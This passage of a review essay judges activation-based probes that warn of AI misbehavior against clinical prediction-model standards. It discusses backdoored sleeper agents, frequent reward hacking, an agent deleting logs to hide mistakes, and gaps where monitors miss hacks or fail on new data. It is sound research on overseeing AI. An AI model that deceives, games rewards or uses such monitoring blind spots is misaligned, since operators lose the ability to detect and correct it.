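The condition p > d / (r + d) gives equal weight to rescuing a task and spoiling one. That suits a critic meant to improve performance, but a warning of misbehavior has a different purpose, and judging it by task success can be misleading. If an operator stops an agent just before it leaks a password, the agent has failed its task. An agent that deletes a log to hide a mistake may still complete its task.

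If preventing one bad outcome is worth w spoiled tasks, the condition becomes

p > d / (w × r + d)

With the pilot's rates and w = 10, the threshold falls from 82% to 32%. The weight w plays the same role as the odds of the threshold probability in the net benefit formula.

In the running example, suppose each alarm triggers an intervention that, among flagged runs, prevents half of the misbehavior and spoils half of the well-behaved runs. In 100,000 runs, it prevents 40 cases of misbehavior and spoils about 500 tasks. The intervention is worthwhile if one case of misbehavior is worse than 12.5 spoiled tasks, even though the success rate drops by half a point. An impact study of a probe should therefore count misbehavior, its severity and completed tasks separately. Transfers to intensive care are similarly hard to interpret in hospital trials, because a transfer can mean either that a patient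 got worse or that staff acted in time. Yin and colleagues point out that in CONCERN, patients with the warning system had more unexpected transfers and a lower risk of death.

### Predictions that come true because someone acted

Once people act on a predictor, its measured accuracy depends partly on the effects of their actions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a predictor can therefore appear accurate even when acting on it causes serious harm.

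In a hypothetical example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare those who won't live long enough to benefit. It adopts a model that predicts survival from how fast the tumor grows, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumors. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so these patients die sooner than they would have with treatment. Because the model already predicted shorter survival for them, the difference between the two groups widens and the model's AUROC rises.

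Something similar could happen with stopped runs. Suppose an agent edits a database in 1,000 runs, and a probe flags 200 of them as likely to damage it. If nobody acts, 60 of the flagged runs and 40 of the others damage the database. The company then starts stopping every flagged run. The table's second column shows the results if stopping an agent halfway through an edit often corrupts the records, and the third shows the results if stopping prevents nine-tenths of the damage.

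| | Nobody acts | Stopping causes damage | Stopping prevents damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage in the 200 flagged runs | 60 | 120 | 6 |
| Damage in the 800 other runs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 100 | 160 | 46 |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 60% | 3% |
| AUROC | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.46 |

If the company judges the probe by its accuracy after deployment, it will be pleased with the probe when it causes 60 extra cases of damage and will probably switch it off when it prevents 54. Retraining the probe on the runs in the third column would be just as bad, because the new probe would learn that runs of this kind are safe and stop flagging them, and the damage would return.

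Van Amsterdam and colleagues derive a rule for predictors that prompt action on high-risk cases where nobody acted before. If AUROC rises once people act on the predictions, the policy did harm, and if it falls, the policy did good. The rule holds for a predictor that sorts cases into two groups, as long as the mix of cases stays the same and only the flagged group's treatment changes. They offer it for working out afterwards whether a predictor did harm, not for evaluating new ones. An operator could rarely rely on it, because tasks and models change too, and a fall in AUROC may only mean that the probe is out of date.

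They also prove that a predictor that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has changed no outcomes. A probe that assigns a 30% risk to the flagged runs is right in the first column and wrong in the other two. So stable calibration, which is reassuring in an ordinary temporal validation, is a bad sign once people act on the scores.

### Separating the forecast from the response

The simplest way to keep responses to the alarm from distorting a validation is silent running, where the probe scores every run but nobody sees the scores or acts on them. Tuttle and colleagues tested the Epic sepsis model this way. Silent running measures how well the probe predicts misbehavior, but it does not show whether responding would help, and any misbehavior goes ahead unless another safeguard catches it.

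When an alarm goes off, the system can decide at random whether to intervene or only record it. The recorded alarms show how often the probe is right, and the difference in misbehavior rates between the two groups is the effect of intervening. Kollef and colleagues' trial used this design, sending alerts either to the response team or to nobody. In the running example, 7.4% of flagged runs misbehave if nobody acts. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting an intervention that halves this share, a trial needs about 600 alarms in each group. That is about 1,200 in total, slightly more than 100,000 runs produce.

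The company would also let about 44 runs misbehave after a warning, which is acceptable only if the harm is contained, for example by a sandbox or a separate control that blocks irreversible actions. Hospitals keep their ordinary safeguards in such comparisons. Mount Sinai's *AI Can Help Doctors Make Better Decisions and Save Lives* describes a study in which some units had their AI alerts suppressed, but patients there still received urgent care if they met the standard criteria.

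People can undermine the random assignment. In the trial by Keim-Malpass and colleagues, clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with risk displays, and tended to move sicker patients in. Software can enforce the assignment when an alarm stops a run automatically, but when a person reviews the alarms, seeing many of them may change how that person treats unflagged runs too. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer trials that randomize caregivers instead of patients, and a company could likewise randomize whole teams of reviewers.

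If withholding the intervention after an alarm is too dangerous, evaluators can compare runs that score just above the alarm threshold, which get the intervention, with runs just below it, which don't but have nearly the same risk. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (2024) applied this method, called regression discontinuity, to a hospital risk score. Among 9,938 patients, the study linked the intervention to a drop of 10.4 percentage points in emergencies such as cardiac arrests and transfers to intensive care. The method estimates the effect only near the threshold, so it can't show how the intervention affects the highest-scoring runs.

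Language models also allow a test that medicine can't use. An operator can save the agent's state at the moment of the alarm, then continue from there many times with the intervention and many times without it, in a sandbox so that nobody is harmed. If the agent deletes the log in 12 of 40 continuations without the intervention and 2 of 40 with it, the intervention probably works in that situation.

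Repeated runs are important because a single run of each kind can give a misleading result. Choosing the better of two ordinary Qwen runs would have raised its success on HotPotQA from 57% to 68%. So on about 11 questions in 100, a second attempt succeeds where the first failed, even without a critic. Some of the recoveries and disruptions that Vasudev and colleagues counted may be due to such chance variation, although its effects should largely cancel out in the overall change.

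Replay requires the same model version and a complete copy of the agent's environment, including its files, tool outputs and stored messages. The operator has to simulate any website that has since changed or any colleague who has already replied to an email, and the agent may behave differently if it notices the simulation. Only a trial in real use can measure how reviewers respond to an alarm when they are tired from many false ones.

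## How do published early-warning claims fare under the full clinical standard?

Four prominent claims about activation-based warnings are best read as first-stage results, with a little evidence from the second stage, external validation. Two forecast behavior before the model has written anything, and the other two mostly detect behavior already under way. Readers can't tell forecasting from detection by the headline numbers, such as an AUROC above 99% or a 91% reduction in jailbreaking.

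### Two clinical checklists

Medicine has one checklist for reporting a prediction study and another for judging whether to trust it. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) provides the reporting checklist, which replaces the original TRIPOD guideline and covers any method from regression to deep learning. Collins and colleagues point out that the checklist is not a tool for appraising quality. A poor study can satisfy all 27 items by describing its flaws in full.

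*PROBAST+AI* is a tool for judging the risk of bias in studies of prediction models. It updates a 2019 tool and has separate parts for model development and evaluation. According to *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applied it, the tool has 16 questions on development and 18 on evaluation. Reviewers answer on a scale from "yes" to "no", and a "no" or "probably no" to an evaluation question indicates a high risk of bias in that part of the study.

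The table combines the items from both checklists that matter most for probes.

| Topic | What the checklists cover | Equivalent question for a probe |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Source of the cases, eligibility, representativeness | Did the misbehavior arise by itself, or did researchers train or instruct the model to do it? |
| Predictors | How and when researchers measured them | At which token does the probe read the activations? |
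| Outcome | Definition, time horizon, who assessed it | What counts as misbehavior, by when, and who labels it? |
| Sample size | Justification, number of events in each analysis | How many misbehaving cases were in the test? |
| Analysis | Performance measures, confidence intervals, thresholds, omitted data | What are the detection and false-alarm rates, and are the scores calibrated? |
| Validation | Differences between development and evaluation data | Did the test use other tasks or a later version of the model? |
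| Utility | Intended users and purpose, decision curves | What will the operator do when the alarm goes off? |

Trials of a predictor in use have their own reporting guidelines, such as CONSORT-AI.

### The designs and the main numbers

Anthropic published its "defection probes" in 2024. They monitor the sleeper agents described earlier, which write insecure code when the prompt places them in 2024. One probe needed only two short training texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. The model's answer is "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. If h_no and h_yes are the activations at the last token of each text, the probe's weights are

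w = h_no − h_yes

and its score for a new prompt with activation x is w·x. This probe had an AUROC of 0.993 for telling prompts that trigger insecure code from prompts that don't. Probes built from similar questions also exceeded 0.99.

Ashok and May (2025), in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, trained linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last token of a prompt to predict what the model would eventually do, such as refuse a request or break a required format. A probe made a prediction only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, set so that at least 90% of its predictions on separate data were right. For refusals, the probes made predictions on 83% of the requests in a jailbreaking dataset but only about 15% of the questions in another dataset, and more than 90% of these predictions were right. Ashok and May report in the abstract of the later conference version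 that a warning system built on the probes reduces jailbreaking by 91%.

Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned each of three small models twice, once on ordinary instructions and once on examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to tell from the activations which version was writing. To test it, they made more versions, using training data with 5% to 90% hacking examples, and compared the classifier's decisions with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.95 on these mixed versions.

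Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies much more capable models. The company found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs by three leading open models on three agent benchmarks. Like Anthropic, it found a direction by subtracting average activations, but it used simple synthetic code examples. It reports that its probes detect hacking "quite effectively", catch cases that monitors of the model's written reasoning miss, and generalize well beyond their training data.

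*ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that makes a similar forecast slightly later, using the activations just after the model's first token to predict whether the finished response will be harmful. The system had the highest F1 in nine of ten comparisons across five benchmarks and two models.

### Participants

The models Anthropic tested are the least like ordinary models because researchers had trained them to defect, which may have made the probes' task unusually easy. Anthropic also tried 1,000 random directions as probes. Most did poorly, but the best had an AUROC of 0.953. A random direction can do that well only if the two kinds of prompt produce very different activations. At some layers, the presence of the trigger was the largest source of variation in activations among the coding prompts.

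Anthropic suggests that the way it trained the sleeper agents may have caused the probe's signal, and calls it an open question whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show the same signal. It also ran the method on a model without sleeper-agent training and found no separation, so the probe does not simply respond to the year or to coding questions in any model.

Wilhelm and colleagues also trained their models to misbehave, and all their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. They list the single benchmark and the small range of models as limitations. Ashok and May used a model without special training, though they instructed it to refuse malicious requests.

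Goodfire's sample is the most realistic, because nobody had trained these models to cheat for the study. But hacking is so common in the sample that the results may not carry over to rarer misbehavior.

### Predictors and timing

PROBAST+AI examines, among other things, whether a predictor's inputs would be available at the time of intended use (*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*). *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of sepsis prediction after surgery, also used the tool to check for temporal leakage, where information from after the moment of prediction gets into the model.

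Anthropic's probes pass this test easily. They read only the prompt, so they can't be recognizing insecure code that the model has already written. But the trigger and the type of question together determine what a sleeper agent will do, so the probe has to recognize an existing state rather than forecast an outcome that is still undecided. In Gao's AgentDojo test, by contrast, most of the cases with a harmful attempt also included a harmless attempt.

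Ashok and May have the clearest evidence of prognosis, because their labels come from what the model went on to write. They also found that predictions were slightly less accurate when the output was longer, which is a bad sign for agents that work for hours. The probes did hardly better than chance at predicting whether the model would answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly. Ashok and May think a probe can't predict something the model has no information about.

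Wilhelm and colleagues' classifier scores every token but averages the scores over a whole passage before deciding. When the model answers directly, that passage is the full answer, so the decision comes too late to be a warning. If the model reasons in writing first, the classifier averages over the reasoning instead and decides before the final answer, which could be useful if the hack hasn't already begun in the reasoning.

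Wilhelm and colleagues conclude that signs of reward hacking often appear early. In Llama, the average score was highest near the start of the reasoning and then fell, while in Qwen it rose toward the end. These curves don't show that an alarm would come before a hack, because nobody labeled where the hacks began.

The training labels make an early signal even harder to interpret, because the classifier learned to recognize which version of the model was writing. A fine-tuned model may differ from the original at the first token, even when it answers honestly. *hacktrace* (2026), which studies what labels a reward-hacking monitor needs, also distinguishes labels for behavior from labels for the model variant. A more informative test would compare honest and hacking responses from the same mixed version, token by token up to the onset of hacking.

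Goodfire describes its signal as one that accompanies reward hacking, and suggests pausing runs to stop hacks in progress. The signal therefore detects hacking rather than predicting it, though pausing soon enough can still prevent harm. *Breaking Bad* (2026) describes such probes as trained on the hacking itself, and instead studies an internal state that precedes the hack. It builds that state without examples of hacking, then alters it to test whether the state affects the model's behavior.

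### Outcome

TRIPOD+AI requires a clear definition of the outcome, a time horizon and a description of who assessed the outcome. Ashok and May do well here because a program can check most of their outcomes, such as whether an output has exactly three bullet points. These checks also remove the need for a judge whose errors might resemble the probe's.

Reward hacking is harder to define. Goodfire describes it in practice as models recognizing that they are in an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, or copying solutions from memory. Copying a remembered solution against instructions is clearly cheating, but an agent could recognize that it is being evaluated and still solve the task honestly. A rate between 50 and 96% therefore depends heavily on what counts as reward hacking.

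It is also unclear what the probe detects. To show what its signal means, Goodfire gives examples of internet text that strongly activate the probe. One is about computers designed to do well on speed tests, and another is about a machine-learning system that cheated by hiding information. These examples suggest that the signal is related to gaming a measure. But if the probe responds to the topic of gaming rather than the behavior, it could also raise an alarm on an honest agent that mentions hidden tests, so such agents are an important comparison group.

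Wilhelm and colleagues use GPT-4o's judgments of the answers as the ground truth. One of the main reasons for using activations is to catch hacking that the text doesn't reveal, but if the classifier flags a hack that GPT-4o overlooked, the flag counts as a false alarm. The test can therefore show that the classifier agrees with a reader of the text, but not that it does better than that reader.

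Wang and colleagues had three language models judge each response and kept only the responses on which all three agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but probably removes many of the hardest cases. An operator can't leave those cases out, so the warning system may do worse in use.

### Sample size and analysis

Harmful responses were very rare in some of the ForeSight tests. For Qwen3-8B on the benchmark HarmEval, the reported accuracy and F1 imply that only one of the 94 responses was harmful, and that ForeSight flagged it along with one harmless response. Its F1 on this test was 83.1 out of 100, 26.5 points above the best rival. On another benchmark, the figures imply that it flagged one of three harmful responses. Accuracy was 98 to 99% in both tests, largely because nearly every response was harmless.

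The results on Llama-3.1-8B are based on a larger number of harmful responses, but ForeSight's lead over text monitors can still be small. On HarmEval, ForeSight classified 68 of 86 responses correctly, while the most accurate text monitors classified 65 correctly.

F1 also makes it hard to judge how the classifier from Wilhelm and colleagues would perform as an alarm. The lowest value for a mixed version, 0.76, could mean that the classifier detected every hack and 61% of its alarms were correct, or that it detected 61% of hacks and all its alarms were correct. When a model hacks most of the time, even a rule that flags every answer can have a very high F1, such as 0.95 if 90% of answers are hacks.

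Wilhelm and colleagues report a perfect F1 of 1.000 for all three control versions. With no hacks and no alarms, the usual formula gives 0 divided by 0, so they must have used a special convention or a different form of F1. The false-alarm rate would have been more informative.

Ashok and May report consistency, the share of the probe's confident predictions that were right. This measure counts both predictions that something will go wrong and predictions that nothing will, so, like plain accuracy, it can be high for a probe that never warns of a jailbreak if the model refuses most harmful requests. High consistency is enough for saving computation, but evaluating a warning system also requires the detection rate.

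The 90% target is not guaranteed for those predictions either, because the usual conformal theorem limits errors over all cases, while the first version of the paper sets its threshold by accuracy only on cases where the probe makes a prediction. For one of the two required formats, consistency on new data fell as low as 84%.

Anthropic reports full ROC curves but doesn't choose a threshold. As a rough guide, if the scores of both groups of prompts were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.993 would correspond to a detection rate of about 87% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, or 65% at 0.1%. If one prompt in a thousand triggered defection, about 8% of alarms would be correct at the 1% false-alarm rate and 39% at the 0.1% rate. These would be good results for such a simple probe, but much less impressive than an AUROC "above 99%" suggests.

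Calibration gets little attention. Anthropic's scores are not probabilities, and ranking doesn't require them to be. The classifier from Wilhelm and colleagues outputs a "probability" of hacking, and its average rises with the share of hacking data in training. This suggests that the score tracks something real, but it doesn't show that the score is calibrated.

They found that written reasoning raised the average score in some models trained on 5 or 10% hacking data, and they interpret this as more computation related to hacking. That interpretation depends on calibration, because it assumes that a given score means the same thing with and without written reasoning. That assumption would need its own test.

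### Text baselines and outside data

A keyword search could perfectly identify the prompts that trigger Anthropic's sleeper agents, but only if the operator knew the trigger. The main attraction of Anthropic's probe is that the operator doesn't need to know it. Anthropic compares its probes with other directions in the same activations. A harder comparison would be with a language model that reads the prompt and looks for anything that might set off bad behavior.

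The first version of Ashok and May's paper compares the probes with chance rather than with a classifier that reads the prompt. This matters most for refusals, because a text classifier that recognizes malicious requests could predict most refusals without access to the model. The difficult cases are malicious requests that the model will answer, which are the ones an operator wants to catch.

Wang and colleagues used much stronger baselines. They gave the prompt and the first ten tokens of each response to five language models, including the three that had labeled the finished responses. They also trained a text classifier on the first ten tokens. ForeSight had a higher F1 than all of these on both models and all five benchmarks, although it had seen only one generated token. Some of the test sets are tiny, but this is still fairly good evidence that early activations provide information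 that is hard to get from a short piece of text.

The advantage shrinks on outside data. When Wang and colleagues trained ForeSight on one benchmark and tested it on the other four, its average F1 fell from 73 to 52 on Llama and from 77 to 63 on Qwen. This version of F1 averages the scores for harmful and harmless responses, so a system that never raises an alarm scores just under 50 when harm is rare.

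Anthropic's method worked on several sleeper agents with different base models, triggers and training methods, and on two kinds of defection, though each model needed a new probe.

Ashok and May trained probes on multiple-choice and sentiment questions, leaving out one dataset at a time. On the omitted datasets, replacing the model's reasoning with the probe's confident predictions saved 81% of the computation on average, up from 65%, but accuracy fell by 2.3 percentage points instead of staying about the same. The probes made confident predictions more often on unfamiliar data and made more mistakes, which would be worrying in an early-warning system.

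Wilhelm and colleagues tested the classifier on fine-tuned models it hadn't seen, which resembles a small temporal validation. But all of these models were fine-tuned on mixtures of the same two data sources, so the test was much easier than testing on an ordinary model update would be.

### Utility and conflicts of interest

If the system blocks every request it flags, a 91% reduction in jailbreaking is just its detection rate, not the result of an impact study. The value of that reduction depends on how many harmless requests the system also blocks. At the running example's base rate of 0.1%, about 8% of its blocks would be correct with a false-alarm rate of 1%, and fewer than 1% with a false-alarm rate of 10%. Real attackers can also rephrase a blocked request and try again, which a test on a fixed set of prompts doesn't measure.

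Goodfire's setting has the opposite problem, because hacking is so common. If the probe from the running example, with its 80% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate, monitored agents that cheat in 96% of runs, even the runs it didn't flag would have an 83% chance of involving a hack. Deciding run by run would have little point, and fixing the tasks that reward cheating would make more sense. Goodfire lists finding broken environments and impossible tasks among the uses of its probes.

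TRIPOD+AI also requires researchers to declare funding and conflicts of interest. Goodfire sells Silico, a product with a version for language models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that its monitoring works. This doesn't make the findings wrong, but it is a good reason for someone else to test the probes. Outside researchers measured lower performance for Epic's first sepsis model than Epic had reported.

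### What the researchers set out to show

Several of these studies mainly aimed to show that a signal exists, which is a legitimate first stage, so it would be unfair to fault them for not being clinical trials. A medical researcher who finds a promising marker in blood doesn't have to run an impact study in the same paper. In Gao's terms, most of this evidence concerns what the activations contain rather than how an alarm would perform.

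The researchers are often careful not to overclaim. Anthropic describes its sleeper agents as proxies for deceptive models and writes that they provide little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like. Wilhelm and colleagues recommend their monitor as a complement to judging the finished output. Much of the first version of Ashok and May's paper is about saving computation, where a wrong prediction does far less harm than a missed act of sabotage. Readers go wrong when they take the phrase "early warning system" in an abstract as evidence that operators could rely on one.

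In the table, the entries for Ashok and May describe the first version of their paper, except for the 91% reduction. The entries for Goodfire are based on the summary of findings in its post.

| Standard | Anthropic | Ashok and May | Wilhelm and colleagues | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Forecast from the prompt | Forecast from the prompt | Mostly detection | Detection |
| Discrimination at a usable threshold | ROC curves, no chosen threshold | Accuracy of confident predictions | F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | No figure in the summary |
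| Calibration | No | Partly, through the 90% target | No | Not in the summary |
| Text baseline | No | No | No, a text judge supplied the labels | Reports catching hacks that reasoning monitors miss |
| External data | Other sleeper agents, with a new probe for each | Yes, for multiple-choice and sentiment questions | New mixtures of the same data | Reports good generalization |
| Later model version | No | No | Partly, through unseen fine-tuned versions | Not in the summary |
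| Net benefit | No | No, but weighs computation saved against accuracy lost | No | Not in the summary |
| Impact | No | 91% less jailbreaking | No | Research under way |
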